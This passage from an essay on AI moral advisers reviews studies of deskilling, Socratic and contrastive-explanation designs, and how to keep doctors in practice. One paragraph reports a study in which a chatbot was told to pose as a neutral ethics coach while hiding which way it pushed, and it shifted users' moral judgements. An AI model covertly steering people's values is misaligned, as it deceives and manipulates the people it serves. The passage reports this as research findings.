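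Other studies suggest that AI can help doctors learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues reported that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later work, though the study included only six doctors. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

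*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Of the review's nine main studies, only the Polish study measured how doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are.

### People who learned with a chatbot

Unlike the Polish study's main comparison, experiments on learning can randomly assign people to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than those without it. When all the students then took an exam without AI, the GPT-4 group scored 17% lower. Liu and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor harmed learning less.

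Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among adults after only ten to fifteen minutes of using AI. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5 and some without. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

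That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet this threshold by copying from GPT-5. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, the researchers instead based exclusions on an initial test taken without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, could have been due to chance.

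How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it:

| Group in the second experiment | Final problems solved |
|---|---|
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% |
| Never had AI | 77% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI. This result fits the idea that verdicts without reasons do the most damage, but it doesn't establish that answers harm learning and hints don't, because people chose how to use the AI. Although the four groups did about equally well on the initial test, those who wanted quick answers may also have been more likely to give up when help disappeared. The 89% for people who had the AI but didn't use it suggests that such differences were large.

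Fifteen minutes is also too short for anyone to forget how fractions work. Some people missed useful practice, and others seem to have stopped trying once they lost the AI's help. Liu and colleagues emphasise this loss of persistence. Reduced effort may also explain the fall in Poland, so people who rely on AI may first try less hard and only later lose ability, if at all. It makes little difference to the patient whether her doctor can no longer spot a domineering brother or has merely stopped looking, but a doctor who has merely stopped looking could start again immediately.

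### How far this applies to moral judgement

Searching a bowel for adenomas resembles one part of moral judgement, which is noticing the moral issues in a case. In both, the doctor has to spot something that nobody has pointed out, and she may look less carefully if she expects a machine to find it. The Polish result is therefore a reasonable warning about advisers that tell doctors which moral issues a case raises. It is much weaker evidence that doctors would lose the ability to weigh autonomy against a patient's life.

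The fraction problems are closer to weighing moral considerations, because people had to work out an answer in several steps. But fractions have correct answers, and participants saw the solution whenever they got one wrong. People rarely get such feedback on moral cases, so those who work through them alone may learn less than the participants did from fractions, and would then lose less by getting help.

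How often people practise a skill also affects how easily they lose it. An endoscopist may do several procedures in a day, while most adults hardly ever add fractions. Moral judgement includes both common and rare tasks, since people judge one another's behaviour constantly but face a serious dilemma only now and then. Everyday practice probably protects their general moral sense, but it does less to protect rare and specialised judgements, such as whether a frightened patient's refusal is really her own.

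Together, the studies make it plausible that people who routinely get moral verdicts from a machine would judge less carefully without it, at least for a while. They give no reason to expect that people will forget how to tell right from wrong. They also cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be, because the results in medicine conflict and the results on learning depend heavily on how people use the AI.

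### What a direct test would need

Humanising Machine Intelligence proposes an experiment in which people make moral decisions themselves, share them with a machine, or leave them entirely to it, and then get a chance to cheat. The experiment would be easy to run, but it would mainly test whether handing over decisions makes people behave worse soon afterwards. Someone might cheat while knowing that it is wrong. In Vallor's terms, that person lacks virtue but still has moral skill.

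To test whether moral skill declines, researchers would have to follow people for months. They could randomly assign junior doctors to three groups: one that discusses ethical cases with colleagues as usual, one that also gets verdicts without reasons from an adviser, and one that gets the same verdicts with reasons. All three groups would judge new cases without help at the start, at the end, and again some months after the adviser is removed. The last test would show whether any decline was temporary.

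Researchers would do better to test each part of moral judgement separately than to measure agreement with the adviser, because people can adopt its opinions without gaining or losing any skill. To test noticing, they could mention in passing in a patient's notes that her brother answered every question, then simply ask what the doctor would do next. To test weighing, they could change one fact and see whether the doctor's answer changes when it should and whether the doctor can say why. To test settling, they could use cases on which nearly all ethicists agree. The people who score the answers shouldn't know which group each doctor was in.

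If 80% of doctors would normally notice the brother, such a trial would need about 290 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, assuming that each doctor judges one case. Testing each doctor on several cases would reduce the number of doctors needed.

The researchers could also tell half of the doctors in each group to look especially carefully. If that closed the gap between those who had used an adviser and those who hadn't, the adviser's users had mostly stopped trying. If the gap remained, they had probably lost some ability. If doctors who got only verdicts did worse than those who also got reasons, the missing reasons would be part of the problem. If both adviser groups fell equally far behind the doctors without an adviser, lost practice would be the more likely cause, and adding explanations wouldn't fix it.

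## Ways to advise without replacing the user's judgement

Designers have to leave some of the deciding to users if users are to keep practising moral judgement. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, from advisers that only ask questions to programs that students use on past cases. Most of these take extra time, and some could lead to a worse decision for the person affected.

### An adviser that only asks questions

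Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who saw his role as helping other people bring out their own ideas. The user always gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant asks whether evidence supports the user's factual claims, whether a key word has more than one meaning, whether the argument is valid, and whether the user's judgements are consistent with each other. With the right sensors, it could also warn users when they are too tired to decide well.

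In the transfusion case, the doctor might begin by typing that she should try again to persuade her patient. The assistant asks why. She says the patient can't really want to refuse, because the patient talks about seeing her children grow up. The assistant asks whether someone can want to live and still refuse blood. The doctor admits that they can, so the remark about the children doesn't show that the refusal is insincere. When the assistant asks what would show that, she says that pressure from someone else would, and then realises that she has never spoken to the patient without the brother in the room. She goes to speak to the patient alone before deciding anything.

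Lara and Deckers propose this design as an alternative to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which ranks options by the user's own values. They object that a user of that adviser has little to do except accept or reject the result, and would judge no better than before if the machine broke down. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, adds that AI could surpass human teaching at improving people morally only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves. Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, suggests that chatbots could start by asking which values matter most to the user, instead of producing a polished answer.

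A Socratic adviser also avoids part of the problem of unfaithful explanations. The doctor can judge the assistant's question about evidence of insincerity by what it leads her to find, so she doesn't need to know why the assistant asked it. However, she still can't tell which important questions the assistant failed to ask.

Choosing those questions takes some moral sense, which Lara and Deckers think computers lack. They write that no computer they know of is more sensitive to human moral interests than a deckchair. An assistant like that could still check facts and logic, but it wouldn't know to ask about a brother at the bedside. Current chatbots can clearly raise points like this, so the design is more practical now than it was in 2019, partly because computers can do more than Lara and Deckers seem to have expected.

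### What trials of Socratic systems have found

The best recent trial tested political discussion rather than personal dilemmas. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered the same questions in writing on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

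The researchers scored each discussion on qualities like how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, and 0.27 higher than those that had answered the questions alone. An effect of 0.31 is small. A randomly chosen chatbot group would have had a better discussion than a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The written questions seem to have added very little on average, so the benefit came mostly from having something respond to people's answers. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed.

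The same language model questioned the participants and scored their discussions, so people may have picked up ways of talking that the model rates highly. The researchers did check its scores against a second model and against human judgements of 108 messages. The trial also measured discussion straight after the conversation, so it can't show that anyone reached better conclusions or could reason better a month later.

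*Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) provides some evidence about lasting effects. In two experiments with 5,000 people, a chatbot asked users to spell out arguments for their views on issues such as abortion and gun regulation. People with extreme views became more moderate, and some also changed their behaviour, for example by giving more money across party lines. After a month, the results were mixed, and there was hardly any change on issues that people hadn't discussed, which suggests that the conversations didn't teach a general skill. In the transcripts, people seemed to consider more points of view but not to argue any better.

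An adviser could also challenge users more directly by arguing the other side. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compared group discussions that included a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or no AI. On average, people backed up their claims about as well with the contrarian teammate (a score of 0.77) as with no AI (0.76), and better with the supportive one (0.86).

### How questions can steer

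In the transfusion example, the assistant asked whether someone can want to live and still refuse blood. If it had instead asked how the doctor would feel if the patient died after a single conversation, the doctor might have gone back to persuade the patient to accept blood. Each question makes one answer more likely, even though neither contains a verdict.

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was largely Socratic. The researchers instructed it to act as an empathetic, neutral ethics coach and to hide which way it was pushing. When people thought an act was not very wrong, it asked about things like irreversible harm, and after five minutes their average wrongness rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. When they thought an act was very wrong, it raised excuses, such as pressure on the person who did it, and the average fell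 from 7.5 to 7.0. People found this chatbot as likeable as one that chatted about things like cats and dogs. It also supplied considerations of its own, but users would have had trouble telling it from a purely Socratic chatbot.

Questions can also shift opinion even when nobody intends them to. Enríquez's chatbot made extreme views more moderate. Many people would welcome that effect, but an extreme view is sometimes right. In a society that accepted slavery, such a tool could have weakened the abolitionists' convictions.

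O'Neill and colleagues argue that outside influence on ethics assistants is unavoidable. Lara and Deckers hope that algorithms can keep their assistant from favouring particular values, yet in one of their sample questions the assistant asks users whether they know that their value is uncommon. They also expect people to find a machine's reasoning harder to resist than a human's.

A hospital could test whether the assistant steers doctors by giving it to doctors who start from opposite answers. Suppose 30 of every 100 who want to try again change their minds, but only five of every 100 who want to accept the refusal do. The assistant's questions may favour accepting, or there may be better reasons to accept. The hospital couldn't tell which from these numbers alone, but it would have a reason to review the questions.

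### When the user needs an answer

Many people who ask for advice want to be told what to do, and if a system only asks them questions, they can get a verdict from a general chatbot instead. Sometimes they are right to want one. For example, the law protects a competent adult's refusal of treatment, and an adviser should tell the doctor this rather than leave them to work it out. Lara and Deckers partly allow for this, since their assistant could alert users whose judgement departs from common sense or the law. Questions also do little for someone who answers them badly, because a doctor who sees nothing wrong with the brother's behaviour may pass every test of consistency.

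Socratic advisers are harder to use in emergencies. The conversations in Li and colleagues' trial took seven minutes, and a patient who is losing blood may not have that long. Doctors could instead use a Socratic adviser beforehand to prepare for likely cases, or afterwards to review what they did. During the emergency, a direct recommendation may be more useful. Meier and colleagues suggest that algorithms like METHAD might one day be valuable when staff face more moral decisions than people could make in time.

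### Explaining why the likely answer may be wrong

An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the recommended option, while a contrastive one gives reasons for preferring it to the option the user probably had in mind and leaves out everything on which the two don't differ. In the transfusion case, the system might say that many doctors would try again because blood would almost certainly save the patient, but that accepting her refusal respects a choice she made freely and with full capacity. The doctor gets a verdict and also sees where her own reasoning may have gone wrong.

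Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this on a task with no moral content. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. One scoring rule, trained on an expert's choices, picked Pilates. Another, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicted that most would pick resistance training. The system then compared the two exercises on each factor:

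difference = weight of the factor × (fit of the recommended exercise − fit of the likely choice)

If flexibility has a weight of 3, and Pilates scores 1 on it and resistance training scores 0, the weighted difference is +3. If muscle building has a weight of 2, and Pilates scores 0.5 and resistance training scores 1, the weighted difference is −1. A language model turned differences like these into a short explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility.

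The final analysis included 628 people. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without AI, and then five more alone. The figures below are adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct during those tasks | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the likely choice | 56% | 47% |
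| Own choice first, then a recommendation contrasted with it | 57% | 43% |

People who read contrastive explanations based on the user's likely choice scored 47% afterwards, eight percentage points higher than those who read ordinary explanations, and did only slightly worse while they had the AI. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation can affect what people learn. Another group, whose explanations used a randomly chosen alternative, scored 41%. The difference between these two contrastive groups could be due to chance, so it isn't clear how much predicting the user's mistake helps. Comparing any two sensible options may give some of the benefit.

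The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded very low scorers only from the groups with AI. Contrastive explanations also did not protect people from bad advice. The system was wrong in four of the 14 tasks, and people followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time.

An exercise expert supplied the answer key for Natalie's case, so the researchers could treat the popular choice as a mistake. This is harder to do with moral advice, because a doctor who wants to try again to persuade her patient may have a reasonable view that the adviser's designers don't share. Buçinca and colleagues also expect people to learn less in tasks such as hiring, where there are fewer facts to pick up. Weighing autonomy against a life is probably more like hiring in this respect than like choosing exercises.

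### Answering before seeing the advice

A simpler design hides the advice until the user has answered. The doctor writes "try again" and her reasons, and only then sees that the adviser recommends accepting. By then she has had to notice what mattered, weigh it and decide for herself.

The evidence for having people decide before they see the advice is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who decided first were less likely to follow wrong advice. In their own experiment, people who decided first followed wrong advice 59% of the time, about as often as those who saw the advice straight away. They suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own choice is especially persuasive. People who decided first also didn't learn significantly more than those given ordinary explanations.

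People also disliked this design, feeling less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast before deciding. Such feelings are a poor guide to whether a design works, since how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned. But the dislike still matters, because a hospital can't benefit from a system that its staff avoid.

Having the doctor answer before she sees the advice also helps the hospital identify doubtful cases, even if she learns nothing from doing so. Suppose the doctor is right in 80% of hard cases and the adviser in 90%, each case has two options, and their mistakes are independent. They agree in 74% of cases, and are right in about 97% of those. When they disagree, the adviser is right only 69% of the time, so those are the cases to send to an ethics committee. If the doctor sees the advice first and tends to go along with it, the hospital learns much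 less from her agreement. Real mistakes overlap more than independent ones would, so the 97% is optimistic.

### Keeping some cases for people

Humanising Machine Intelligence proposes that automated systems refer a random sample of each kind of case to people to decide. People would become complacent if they were never asked for input, but requiring it every time would defeat the purpose of automation. Random selection also prevents staff from keeping the easy cases and leaving the system the difficult ones that would teach them most.

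Having doctors decide a small sample of cases unaided may not be enough to preserve their skill. In the toy model of practice and decay, a doctor who decides 10% of her cases unaided ends up with a skill of 0.29. To keep it at 0.60, the hospital would have to reserve about 38% of her cases. If she sees only ten difficult refusals a year, a 10% sample gives her one to decide herself. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with moral advice.

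According to the project, the moral benefits of automation may sometimes justify de-skilling, but in other areas the risk of de-skilling may be great enough to avoid automation entirely.

### Using advisers only for teaching

Meier and colleagues suggest using METHAD to train medical students and future ethicists. They also mention informal guidance for patients and relatives in minor cases, but in a later paper Meier proposes limiting METHAD to teaching for now.

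METHAD's recommendations differ from ethicists' judgements on a quarter of new cases, but the program is well suited to teaching, where a mistake would not harm a patient. Students could judge a case, run it through the program, and use the weights to work out whether their judgement or its recommendation was mistaken. They could also alter one answer, such as whether the patient has capacity, and predict how the recommendation would change.

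Lara and Deckers describe an older teaching program about Dax Cowart, a real patient who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on stopping his painful treatment. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and periodically asked students whether to grant his request. Between decisions, it presented new information and points of view that might change their minds. *Blackboard's AI Conversations and the Potential of Socratic AI Chatbots* (2026) describes 79 trainee teachers who discussed social justice with a chatbot. The chatbot's repeated questions moved them from superficial answers to more reflective ones, but people who give better answers under questioning may not judge better on their own.

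The main limitation is that students practise mostly on cases someone else has described. When a written case mentions the brother, they have much less to notice for themselves. Vallor doubts that simulators can replace experience, and her doubt applies most strongly here. Teaching also doesn't stop qualified doctors from consulting a general chatbot on the ward.

### When practice costs a patient something

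A doctor who makes a worse decision because she is practising harms her patient, whereas someone learning chess can lose games without hurting anybody else.

Suppose a hospital has 100 hard refusals a year. The adviser is right in 90% of them, and doctors on their own in 80%. If doctors ask the adviser every time, they fall out of practice and catch only one in ten of its mistakes, so nine patients a year get the wrong decision. Now the hospital reserves 20 cases for doctors alone. They get four of those wrong. In the other 80 cases the adviser makes eight mistakes, but the doctors are now in practice and catch half of them. The total is eight patients, one fewer than before. If practice had raised the share of mistakes they catch to only 20%, the total would have been more than ten. (This assumes that doctors never overrule good advice.)

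Even when the total falls, the 20 patients in the reserved cases have a 20% chance of a wrong decision, compared with 9% if the hospital had reserved no cases. They bear a greater risk so that the hospital treats other patients better. A doctor who wrongly overrode one of these patients could hardly justify it by saying she needed the practice.

Hospitals already face this problem when they train surgeons, so a senior surgeon watches the trainee operate and can take over. Doctors' moral decisions could be supervised in the same way. In a reserved case, the doctor decides alone and writes down her reasons, and the hospital compares her decision with the adviser's before anyone acts on it. If they differ, an ethicist settles the matter. If the doctor and the adviser make mistakes independently, about five of the 20 cases would go to the ethicist. If the ethicist is right in 90% of those, about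 one of the 20 patients would get the wrong decision. The doctor still gets her practice, and the main drawback is the time the ethicist needs.

This doesn't help when there is no time for a second look. In an emergency, the doctor should act on whichever judgement is most likely to be right, even if it is the adviser's, and practise on the case afterwards.

The conflict also changes if patients value being judged by a person. Humanising Machine Intelligence suggests that respecting people properly may partly consist in using moral skill when making decisions that seriously affect their lives. Some patients might accept a slightly higher risk of error to have a doctor think about them herself, but a hospital would have to ask them.

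### Whether accuracy and fairness still conflict with explainability

Asking users to answer before they see the AI's advice does the most to ease the conflict between accuracy and explainability. A hospital could use a black box that is more accurate than any explainable adviser, and the doctor's own answer would help it catch some of the black box's mistakes. When the two agree, the doctor can also give the patient her own reasons. Records of both answers could help reveal unfairness, though not a prejudice that doctors and the adviser share. If they disagree about 15% of patients who speak fluent English and 40% of those who don't, one of them is probably misjudging the second group.

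With a Socratic adviser, nobody has to trust a black box's verdict, but accuracy becomes mostly the doctor's responsibility, so the patient's treatment depends more on how well the doctor on duty reasons. The design does ease one fairness problem, because its questions can cover whether a patient wants her brother to decide for her, which METHAD's form cannot record.

Contrastive explanations ease the conflict between explainability and accuracy only if a readable model is accurate enough to make the recommendation, because its weights then provide a faithful contrast. If a chatbot writes the contrast itself, the stated difference may not be the one that decided its advice. The benefits also vary between people. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who like to consider opposing views scored 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for those who don't, so patients would gain less if their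 doctor were in the second group.

Reserving cases by lottery for doctors to decide without the adviser doesn't make the adviser more accurate or explainable. It moves some of the risk to the patients in those cases, though a fair lottery doesn't single out any group. It also gives the hospital a randomised comparison of decisions made with and without the adviser, which could show whether the adviser treats some patients worse than doctors do.

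Restricting an adviser to teaching protects patients from the direct effects of its mistakes but also denies them its help. Its biases could still affect patients through the students it teaches. METHAD leaves out justice, so students who learned medical ethics mainly from its form might get used to judging each patient's case without considering whether other patients need the same bed.
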